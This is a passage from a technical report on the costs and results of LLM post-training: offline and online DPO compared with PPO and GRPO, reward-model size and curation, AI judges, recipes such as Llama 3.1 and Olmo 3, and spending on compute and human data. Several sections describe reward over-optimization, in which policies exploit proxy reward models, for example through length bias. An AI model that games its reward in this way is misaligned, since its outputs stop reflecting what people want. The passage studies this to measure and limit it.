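| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved 56% of online DPO's improvement on Math500 but only 24% on AlpacaEval. Refreshing the answers every ten updates recovered almost all of the AlpacaEval improvement, and refreshing them every 100 updates was enough on Math500. Semi-online DPO had the lowest score on Arena-Hard, at 43.0, but when an older version of GPT-4 was the judge, it scored 59.4, almost the same as online DPO's 60.1.

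The offline policy in this test already trained on answers from its own starting model. Its disadvantage therefore came from using the same answers throughout, and a developer could not have removed it by choosing a better-matched public dataset. Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly, and neither was clearly better. These results suggest that the comparisons between DPO and PPO in 2023 and 2024 largely measured the difference between training on answers collected beforehand and training on answers generated during training.

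The return of quality brings back some of the cost. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and DPO trains on the best and the worst. With models of equal size and $N$ parameters, the operations per token position are

$$\underbrace{8 \times (2N + 2N)}_{\text{generate, score}} + \underbrace{2 \times (2N + 6N)}_{\text{reference, update}} = 48N$$

GRPO would need $96N$ for the same eight answers, and PPO would need $160N$. Online DPO therefore uses 70% fewer operations than PPO in this example, but three times as many as offline DPO with a ready-made pair, which takes $16N$. At 7 billion parameters, the models for online DPO take up 140 GB in training, compared with 252 GB for PPO. If no suitable reward model exists, the developer must also train one.

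Online DPO's time savings are less certain, because it still generates answers token by token, which is the slowest part of PPO. Semi-online training helps because the policy can generate the answers for many updates in one large parallel batch. Lanchantin and colleagues expect the speedup to grow with the number of updates between refreshes and to depend on the software. Noukhovitch's asynchronous experiments, in which online DPO was the most robust to training on old answers, suggest that the time savings can be substantial.

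Online training also had side effects. Answers to the chat prompts grew longer because the reward model tended to score longer answers higher, and the team had to correct for this when choosing which version of the model to keep. A model trained only on chat prompts dropped from 47.4 to 35.0 on Math500. Training on both kinds of prompt avoided this loss, scoring 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval. Although DPO doesn't use a critic, its runs also often diverged suddenly until the team changed an optimizer setting.

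### Small models, AI judges and unequal effort

Most of these models have between 770 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest has 34 billion. Tang's group found that the online advantage persisted as policies grew, but the policies they tested were far smaller than leading commercial models. Nearly all the training data is public. Much of it contains answers from other models, which puts offline DPO at a disadvantage. A company that collects fresh comparisons of its own model's answers, as Meta did for Llama 2, might lose less by using DPO.

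The use of AI judges can also affect which method wins. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which summary was better, DPO won 47% of the time against PPO. When the prompt also asked which was more concise, DPO won 54%. A lead of a few points in a test with one judge and one prompt is therefore weak evidence. In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, the AlpacaEval score kept rising through three passes of PPO training, while the score for following precise instructions peaked after half a pass and the mathematics score after one. Someone who relied on AlpacaEval alone would have trained for too long and probably overrated PPO.

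The experiments also differed in how much they tuned each method. The Tsinghua team improved PPO with several changes, but for DPO it mainly tried different batch sizes. Rafailov's group hardly tuned DPO, and its dialogue test used a PPO model that others had trained. Ivison's group tried different settings for both methods in pilot runs, which makes its small advantage for PPO more credible than the larger gaps in the other studies.

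None of these projects gave each method the same budget. Tang's group compared policies at equal KL divergence and did not equalize compute. A developer who shortens training by three days by choosing DPO could spend the money saved on better preference comparisons. In Ivison's results, better data improved performance several times as much as switching from DPO to PPO did.

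## Experiments on smaller reward models and on doing without one

PPO, GRPO and online DPO all need something to score the policy's answers, usually a reward model. The reward model's size affects both the cost of a run and how far the policy can train before over-optimization begins.

### What a larger reward model costs

A developer trains the reward model once and then runs it on every rollout. With $N_r$ parameters, $M$ comparisons, $G$ rollouts and $T$ tokens in each prompt and answer, the number of operations is

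$$12\,N_r T M + 2\,N_r T G$$

With the 65,000 comparisons and one million rollouts in Stiennon's project, scoring the rollouts takes about 2.6 times as many operations as training the reward model. In PPO, the critic is usually the same size as the reward model, and running and updating it takes another $8N_rTG$ operations.

Ouyang and colleagues avoided most of this computation with InstructGPT by pairing their largest policy, which had 175 billion parameters, with a reward model and critic of only 6 billion each. They wrote that this saved a lot of computing, and that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it less suitable as a starting point for the critic. Per token, the policy and reference model needed 1,750 billion operations and the two smaller models 60 billion. Using 175 billion parameters for all four would have taken 3,500 billion, almost twice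 as many. Shrinking the reward model and critic further, to 0.6 billion parameters each, would have saved only another 3%, so a very small reward model matters most when the policy is also small.

### Early evidence that size helps

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

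Enlarging the reward model was also a cheaper way to gain accuracy than collecting more labels. Going from 32,000 to 65,000 human labels would cost about $22,000 at $0.67 each. Doubling a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model would add about $15 of computing, or $60 if the critic doubles as well, at the H100 rate used earlier and assuming 500 tokens per prompt and answer. Real runs are less efficient, but the larger model would still be cheaper if these computing estimates were a hundred times too low.

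The larger reward model was better at recognizing small improvements. When labelers made small edits to improve summaries, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored the edited version higher 79.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. But the larger model was still biased toward longer summaries. When the edit made a summary shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

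### How a small reward model fails

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't show what happens when a policy trains against it for a long time. Stiennon's team trained policies to different degrees against an early reward model and had people judge the summaries they wrote. With more training, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until those the reward model rated higher were the ones people liked less.

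Gao and colleagues measured this in more detail, with a model in place of the people. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the "gold" standard and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. They also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one.

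One question in the best-of-$n$ test asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 answers to choose from, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored almost four times as high and the gold model scored far lower. Single questions give erratic results, but averages over many questions followed smooth curves. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores were close to

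$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement and $\beta$ describes how quickly over-optimization cancels it. Gao's group chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and the formula correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all proxies, while $\beta$ fell steadily as the proxy grew. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so a small change in $\beta$ moves the peak a long way. The table shows this for made-up values, with $\alpha = 1$ for both reward models.

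| KL divergence | Gold score, smaller reward model ($\beta = 0.5$) | Gold score, larger reward model ($\beta = 0.4$) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) | 1.63 |
| 20 | 1.12 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 55 | 0.00 | 1.48 |

With the smaller reward model, the policy's gold score reaches a lower peak, at about a third of the KL divergence where it peaks with the larger one. If training continues to a divergence of 55, the policy loses everything it gained. A developer who saves money on the reward model therefore has to watch more closely for when to stop. In these experiments, the KL penalty acted much like stopping early and did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao's group warned that this result might depend on the settings.

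More data also reduced over-optimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Weak evidence suggested that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization, whether that loss results from model size or from the amount of data. If so, a developer can compensate for a small reward model by training it on more comparisons.

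The return on extra comparisons may diminish quickly, though. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. By this formula, going from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by about 3%, provided that $K$ is large enough. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. The measured gains fitted $\sqrt{\log M}$ far better than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, although for the smallest proxy plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from a fixed policy and did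 not train one, so their results leave open how the formula carries over to PPO.

Both studies also treat the gold model as the truth. They measure how closely a proxy matches the gold model's labels, without checking whether those labels reflect what people want.

### Curated data in place of size

Skywork-Reward-V2 is the strongest case for small reward models. Liu and colleagues trained eight, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 26 million comparisons selected from a pool of 40 million. Based on the earlier estimate of their labelers' output, people checked around 100,000 comparisons, equal to about 0.4% of the number used for training.

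Language models labeled the training pairs, and the human labels mainly guided which pairs were selected. The team tested each new reward model on the human-labeled pairs. When the reward model got a pair wrong, a program searched for eight similar unchecked pairs to label next. When it was right with 75% confidence, the program searched for two. The language models were given similar human-labeled pairs as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

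The remaining tens of millions of pairs needed no more human work. The team kept a pair if the best reward model so far agreed with its existing label. Otherwise, language models judged it again. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, filtered the data further.

The table compares some of the results with those of older models. The seven benchmarks measure how often a reward model ranks a better answer above worse ones. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the worse answer has the more attractive style.

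| Reward model | Parameters | Average of seven benchmarks | RM-Bench, hard part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 70.9 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 59.7 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 | 8 billion | 79.3 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| Earlier Skywork, Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 69.1 | 49.3 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 73.8 | 54.0 |

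The 1.7-billion-parameter model had a higher average than INF-ORM, the best earlier open model, which is about 40 times larger. The two Llama-based Skywork models are the same size, so the 16.7-point gap between them comes mostly from the data and training. The Qwen3 models, trained on the same data, still gained 8.4 points between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. That is about 2.2 points per doubling, close to Stiennon's figure on a very different test. The smallest models were weak at detecting factual errors and at scoring answers to questions with several equally good answers.

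Adding more data did little without curation. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small starting set did not improve the model, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best 70-billion-parameter model. In a test of the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3.

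The kind of human label also mattered. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points, which is within the variation between the data subsets. The improvement was 1.1 points when labelers also had written guidance for each pair, and 3.2 when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well. Skywork's approach therefore replaced a large model with a small number of expensive labels, and a developer who buys quick, cheap labels may gain much less.

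Training on so many pairs is affordable. One pass over 26 million pairs would cost about $2,000 for an 8-billion-parameter model and $18,000 for a 70-billion-parameter one, assuming 500 tokens per prompt and answer. Liu's team accepted that 70-billion-parameter models would score higher, but ruled them out because they are costly to train and difficult to deploy.

Other projects have made reward models smaller by narrowing their task. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, describes models with as few as 400 million parameters that rival models over 175 times larger at judging reasoning and safety, but are still weak at judging conversation. *CodeScaler* (2026) trained reward models only for programming. A policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter version averaged 35.4 on coding benchmarks, compared with 29.3 for a policy trained with a general 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. Using the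 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of CodeScaler raised the average to 37.2 and 38.6.

Using a smaller reward model reduces scoring time, but by less than the reduction in size. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses reward models to choose between finished answers. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter reward model with a 3-billion-parameter one made scoring 1.9 to 2.3 times faster, with about the same accuracy.

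### Letting a large model score the answers

A developer can also skip the reward model and have a general language model score each rollout. Lee and colleagues call this direct RLAIF. The prompt describes what makes a good answer and asks for a rating from 1 to 10. A program reads the probability of each rating and computes the average:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid x, y)$$

If the model gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is 7.1. The program rescales the score to between −1 and 1 and uses it as the reward.

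To save computing, Lee's team used PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a model the same size as the policy, as the scorer in direct RLAIF. People preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the SFT model's 74% of the time, and its helpful dialogue 66% of the time. Another policy was trained with a reward model that had learned from the same small model's comparisons, and its summaries beat the SFT model's 68% of the time. When people compared the two policies' summaries directly, they preferred those from direct RLAIF 60% of the time.

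Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons: a reward model is an imperfect copy of its labeler, and unlike a general model, it goes out of date as the policy changes. The experiment did not separate the two effects. The scorer has its own biases, which the policy can still learn to exploit.

Direct RLAIF needs no comparisons and no reward model training, but the labeler has to score every rollout. With a small labeler, this costs little more than running a reward model of the same size, because only the instructions add tokens. With a large one, it can cost more than the labels it replaces. At GPT-4o's February 2025 price, rating a million summaries one at a time, at roughly 800 tokens each, would cost about $2,000, compared with $910 for labeling 92,000 pairs, and a longer run would cost proportionally more. Direct RLAIF more clearly saves time and the work of collecting new comparisons as the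 policy changes.

*Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) avoids both training and written ratings by using two existing models from the same family, one well aligned with human preferences and one poorly aligned. An answer's reward is its log-probability under the better-aligned model minus its log-probability under the other. Suppose the better-aligned model gives answer A a log-probability of −80 and answer B −70, while the other gives them −95 and −78. A's reward is 15 and B's is 8, so A wins even though the better-aligned model gives B a higher probability. The method resembles DPO's implicit reward. In tests of 221 pairs of models, the rewards were more accurate when the two models differed more in alignment. A pair of 7-billion-parameter models reached 82.6% on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, when the prompt included instructions for each subject, compared with 85.2% for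 Skywork's 0.6-billion-parameter model. The method needed no new human labels, but the developers of the better-aligned model had already paid for its preference training.

Reasoning reward models use more compute because they write out an analysis before giving a verdict. An 8-billion-parameter reward model needs about 8 trillion operations to read a prompt and answer totaling 500 tokens. A 32-billion-parameter model that reads the same text and writes 500 tokens of reasoning needs 64 trillion, and it has to generate those tokens one at a time.

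The extra reasoning helps mainly on questions with a right or wrong answer. On JudgeBench, which uses difficult questions of this kind, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 74.8% at its low effort setting and 86.2% at its high one, compared with 80.0% for Skywork's best 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million pairs. At high effort, o3-mini judged every coding pair correctly, compared with 78.6% for the Skywork model, but the Skywork model did better on knowledge questions, 76.6% to 67.5%. Repeating the reasoning added little. J1, a 70-billion-parameter reasoning judge, improved from 72.9% to 73.7% on another correctness test when it took a majority vote over 32 attempts. These scores come from a comparison by the Skywork team, which has an interest in the outcome.

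The largest judge isn't always necessary, even for reasoning. *DRT* (2026) trained a model to reason about images and text with Qwen3 judges of different sizes. Every judge with at least 14 billion parameters gave results within one point of those from the 235-billion-parameter judge. The judges could check the steps against reference solutions, which makes the task easier. Training with the largest judge produced the most concise reasoning, probably because telling a useful step from a redundant one takes finer judgment.

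Reasoning judges do not prevent over-optimization either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a reasoning judge reached the highest peak quality of the four policy sizes, but its quality began to fall after about 130 steps. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320, and the two smaller ones peaked near the end of the run. Gao's group had found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because one is based on training steps and the other on KL divergence. Still, a judge that is adequate for a small policy may need closer monitoring with a larger one.

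### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

Most of the evidence for small reward models comes from benchmarks, which are useful only if a higher score leads to a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder test of reward models, and checked it against actual use. It has 1,865 prompts, mostly new and from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

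The team first used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks. Reward models with higher RewardBench 2 scores tended to choose better answers, with a correlation of 0.87, so a more accurate reward model is worth the extra money for this use.

The result was different with PPO, which Malik and colleagues used to train the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with 17 reward models. The model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before this training, and the version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Very poor reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version. Ivison's group had similarly gained only 0.6 points by replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one.

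Skywork's 0.6-billion-parameter model scores 61.3 on RewardBench 2, well within this range, so on accuracy alone it might train such a policy as well as a much larger reward model would. But Malik's team reported each policy at its best point in training. Gao's results would predict that a policy can train longer with a better reward model before it gets worse, and this way of reporting hides that advantage.

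In PPO, the reward model's origin mattered more than its accuracy. Policies did much worse when the reward model and the policy had different starting models, even when both descended from Llama 3.1 and the reward model had one of the highest scores. Performance also fell when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts than the policy was training on. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. Retraining a reward model from the policy's own starting model takes little computing, but unlike downloading a free one, it requires access to the comparisons used to train the original.

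## Training recipes and spending from 2023 to 2026

A model's recipe is the sequence of training stages and data sources its developer chose. The recipes that developers have described show which of the cheaper methods they used for their own models and what they kept paying for.

### Zephyr and UltraFeedback

In 2023, Hugging Face released Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained on a small budget using AI labels and DPO. Its developers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model, on conversations written by ChatGPT, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, the public dataset that later did best in Ivison's tests. UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's scores for four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes turning such scores into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

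At half a second of A100 time per pair, one pass of DPO over 60,000 pairs takes about eight GPU-hours and costs less than $20. The same number of human comparisons would have cost $300,000 to $1.2 million at the $5 to $20 each that Lambert gave in Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025*. His later book gives a lower range, starting at $1, but even at that price the labels would have cost over 3,000 times as much as the computing. Building UltraFeedback required paying for GPT-4, though Hugging Face got the finished dataset for free. Google's labeling procedure would have cost about $6,600 for 60,000 pairs at 2023 prices, and UltraFeedback's method of scoring four answers on several qualities probably cost more.

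AI feedback appealed to teams because it saved work as well as money. Lambert, whose team at Hugging Face had struggled to use the human comparisons it bought, writes that many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models to avoid building a human dataset from scratch.

### Llama 3.1

For Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, Meta kept the human comparisons and dropped PPO. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* (2026) outlines the six rounds of training. In each round, Meta trained a reward model, had the current best models write several answers to each prompt, and used the reward model to pick the good ones. It then fine-tuned on those answers, a technique called rejection sampling, and finished the round with DPO. The recipe had no online reinforcement learning, because the reward model only filtered answers.

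A Llama 3 team member quoted by Interconnects said that this loop performed best in Meta's tests and was simple enough for groups working separately on coding or mathematics to add their data to it. For a large developer, DPO's simplicity may therefore matter more than the GPU-hours it saves.

Meta does not appear to have saved money on preference labels for Llama 3. Thomas Scialom, who led alignment work on the model, said he would spend "100%" of his alignment data budget on preferences instead of written instructions. Lambert guessed, from the Llama 2 numbers and from rumors, that Meta spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data. He also described the amount of data as similar to Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons, which would cost $7 million to $28 million at $5 to $20 each. The two estimates agree, but this adds little confidence because both come from Lambert and rely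 on Llama 2 data.

### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) set out to beat Meta's post-training with a much smaller organization. Its Tülu 3 recipe, from November 2024, has three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO on comparisons labeled by language models, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution, and rewards the policy only if the answer passes. This stage needs no preference labels or reward model. Ai2 bought no human data for Tülu 3, but Lambert, who worked on it, estimates that the project cost more than $1 million.

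Olmo 3, which Ai2 released a year later, applies the same three stages to models that reason at length before answering. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called delta learning, which takes the preferred answer from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model of the same family, on the assumption that the larger model usually answers better. The developer therefore doesn't have to pay for a person or a model to judge each pair. Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO on these pairs improved the model beyond what fine-tuning alone could do and prepared it for reinforcement learning.

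Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Post-training accounted for about nine of those days, or $440,000. These figures mostly cover applying a recipe that the team had already developed on smaller models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measures the cost of developing that recipe, for both model sizes and for the reasoning and ordinary chat versions.

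| Stage | Final runs, GPU-hours | Development, GPU-hours | Development as a multiple of final runs | Total at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,293 | 278,342 | 13 | $0.60 million |
| DPO | 1,947 | 65,322 | 34 | $0.13 million |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,297,488 | 11 | $2.83 million |
| All post-training | 138,382 | 1,641,152 | 12 | $3.56 million |

This is the best available check on Lambert's multiple of 10 to 100 for recipe development, which also appears in Manning's *Appendix C. Practical Issues*. All three stages fall within his range, two of them near the bottom. DPO has the highest multiple because its final runs were tiny and the team tried many variants. The final DPO runs cost about $3,900 in total, and the experiments leading up to them cost about $131,000. Choosing DPO for its low price per run therefore saves less than that price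 suggests, although the whole DPO stage used only 4% of the post-training computing.

Some of the money saved on labels goes to computing instead. Ai2 used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer to generate synthetic data for fine-tuning and DPO and to filter prompts for reinforcement learning. An hour on one of Frontier's AMD chips is not equivalent to an hour on an H100, but by Morrison's emissions estimates, this work used slightly more energy than all the final training runs combined, including pretraining.

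Reinforcement learning accounted for most of the spending because the reasoning models' rollouts were long, averaging over 10,000 tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the final DPO run took 661 GPU-hours, while the final reinforcement learning took 95,900. Reinforcement learning raised scores above those of the models after DPO by 8 to 13 points on tests of instruction following and by 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning.

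### Recipes without a DPO stage

By then, most leading developers who publish their recipes had dropped DPO. Finbarr Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3 with Lambert, told Interconnects that DPO began to disappear with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek centered its recipe on large-scale reinforcement learning with GRPO, and developers who followed usually added preferences through a reward model or another part of the reward.

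In 2026 several developers added a further stage, multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Xiaomi introduced it with MiMo Flash V2 in January. The company trained about six specialist models, for subjects such as mathematics and coding, and then merged their skills into one general model, the student. The student writes its own answer to a prompt, and training adjusts it at each token toward the probabilities that the relevant specialist, the teacher, would have given. The quantity to minimize at each position is

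$$\sum_{v} \pi_{\text{student}}(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. If the student gives two tokens 50% each and the teacher gives them 80% and 20%, the sum is 0.22, and it falls to zero once the student matches the teacher. An answer of 10,000 tokens supplies 10,000 such corrections, while a program that checks the final result supplies one reward.

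DeepSeek merged more than ten specialists this way to make its April model, DeepSeek V4, and Nvidia did the same for its June model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nvidia reported that teachers could not be merged well if their training had differed too much from the student's. It had this problem because its teams had developed the teachers and student in parallel. Other developers did not use the technique. Z.ai trained GLM-5 with successive stages of reinforcement learning, and Microsoft combined three specialists by fine-tuning on their written reasoning.

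These recipes include much less detail about where preference labels come from. Lambert guesses that developers still use some human comparisons, but that synthetic data plays a much bigger role and reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. The Interconnects summary of the 2026 recipes includes no costs.

He also has a theory about why developers dropped DPO. Ai2 fine-tuned Olmo 3 largely on answers from other companies' models, chiefly Qwen and DeepSeek, and those answers differ a good deal from what the Olmo base model would write. He thinks DPO corrects problems caused by this mismatch, and that a developer that generates its fine-tuning data with its own specialist models has fewer such problems to correct. If he is right, DPO remains good value for a small team that starts from other models' outputs.

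| Recipe | Source of preference labels | Training after the first fine-tuning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 2023 | GPT-4's scores, from a public dataset | DPO | Under $20 of computing per pass (calculated) |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | People | Six rounds of rejection sampling and DPO | $10–20 million or more for labels (Lambert's guess) |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | Language models | DPO, then RLVR | Over $1 million in all (Lambert's estimate) |
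| Olmo 3, 2025 | Larger model's answer preferred to smaller model's | DPO, then RLVR | $3.56 million of post-training computing, with experiments |
| MiMo Flash V2 and DeepSeek V4, 2026 | Probably mostly synthetic (Lambert's guess) | Specialists, then distillation into one model | No figure |

### Total spending on post-training

Meta's spending on post-training rose despite cheaper labels and algorithms. Lambert estimates in Interconnects that post-training cost far less than $1 million in total for the first LLaMA (early 2023, supervised fine-tuning only), $10 million to $20 million for Llama 2, and over $50 million for Llama 3.1. The Llama 2 figure is consistent with his corrected estimate of about $8 million for that model's labels. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, Meta switched to a cheaper algorithm and, by his account, bought a similar amount of preference data, yet the estimated total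 at least doubled.

Much of the increase was probably wages. Lambert estimates that around 200 people worked on Llama 3.1 post-training, which at $250,000 a year each would cost $50 million a year. Neither DPO nor AI labeling reduces that cost much. His totals are an outsider's guesses, based mainly on headcount and data costs, so the increase is more certain than the amounts.

Computing for post-training grew as well. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used to take about 100 times as much computing for pretraining as for post-training. InstructGPT was close to that ratio, with post-training that used 1.8% as much computing as pretraining. Around September 2024, the techniques behind reasoning models made it worthwhile to use far more computing for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques can match a model's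 performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model, and GPT-5 probably took less computing to train than GPT-4.5.

Olmo 3's final post-training runs used 11% as much computing as its final pretraining runs, about ten times the earlier ratio. Lambert thinks post-training can make up 40% or more of total computing for models like OpenAI's o1.

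Hardly any of this growth came from preference training. DPO, including all its experiments, used 0.8% of the GPU-hours that went into Olmo 3, while reinforcement learning on checkable answers used 17%. The computing for preference training stayed about as small as it had been for InstructGPT. Developers spent heavily instead on this kind of reinforcement learning, which belongs to the same stage of training and uses much of the same software.

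### Human data compared with computing

Zhu and Kang make the largest claim about human data in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They compared the total estimated 2024 revenue of companies that sell labeled data, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total computing cost of training six leading models of that year, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The labeling revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost.

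Zhu and Kang state in a footnote that they count only the final training runs, and that choice largely produces the result. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research and development computing that went to final runs at three companies: 9.6% at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If $f$ is that share, then

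$$\frac{\text{labeling revenue}}{\text{all R\&D computing}} = 3.1 \times f$$

which gives 0.30, 0.38 and 0.70. On this rough conversion, developers spent between 1.4 and 3.4 times as much on computing as on human data. The three companies aren't a representative sample, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models, so the lower ratios are more plausible.

The two largest vendors, Scale and Surge, together took in well under half of what OpenAI, one of their customers, spent on research and development computing in 2024. OpenAI spent about $5 billion. Scale's reported revenue that year was $870 million, and Surge's was more than $1 billion, according to *Feeding the machine*.

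The revenue figure is also a poor measure of spending on comparisons. Vendors sell written answers and evaluations too, and Scale has a subsidiary for labeling images. The figure also excludes annotators whom developers manage themselves, as Google does. Lambert warned in Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model* that buyers find it increasingly hard to be sure that none of a vendor's "human" data comes from a language model.

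Zhu and Kang support their case with two smaller projects, one of which is MiniMax's M1 reasoning model. MiniMax trained it with reinforcement learning on about 140,000 samples, using $500,000 of computing. At an assumed $100 per sample, human-made data would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computing. But the ratio depends heavily on which computing is counted, since $14 million is only about a tenth of the $141 million MiniMax spent on research and development computing over about a year. The $14 million is also hypothetical, because Zhu and Kang don't know whether MiniMax paid people for the data.

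Zhu and Kang's estimate that labeling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024 is harder to accept. Scale and Surge alone took in nearly $1.9 billion in 2024, and dividing that by 88 gives about $21 million for 2023. Llama 2's labels alone may have cost $8 million that year. Zhu and Kang attribute the figure largely to Mercor, which grew from almost nothing, so it may be an average of companies' growth rates rather than the growth in total costs.

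### What developers buy now

Spending on human data has kept rising. Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI developers, had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, according to Weinberg and Hornstein in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Mercor's revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion, of which contractors reportedly receive 60% to 70%, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Weinberg and Hornstein also reported that Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, was earning nearly $1 billion a year from AI training, up from an annual rate of $550 million in January.

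Computing still costs more than human data. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Mercor's revenue from all makers of foundation models in those six months was about $560 million, or 9% of Anthropic's figure. That percentage understates spending on human data relative to computing, because Anthropic's figure includes its own everyday use of Claude and Mercor has several large competitors. But Mercor and Handshake together were earning about $3 billion a year from all their customers, a quarter of Anthropic's annualized spending on this computing.

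Developers once paid for large numbers of quick judgments, and now they pay lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates to grade answers. *Mercor* (Kim, 2026) lists the work as evaluating outputs, writing preference data, trying to provoke harmful behavior, and building environments for reinforcement learning. Lambert adds writing prompts, which determine what topics a model practices. A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an office program, in which a model attempts a task and software checks whether it succeeded. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, which designs such environments, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

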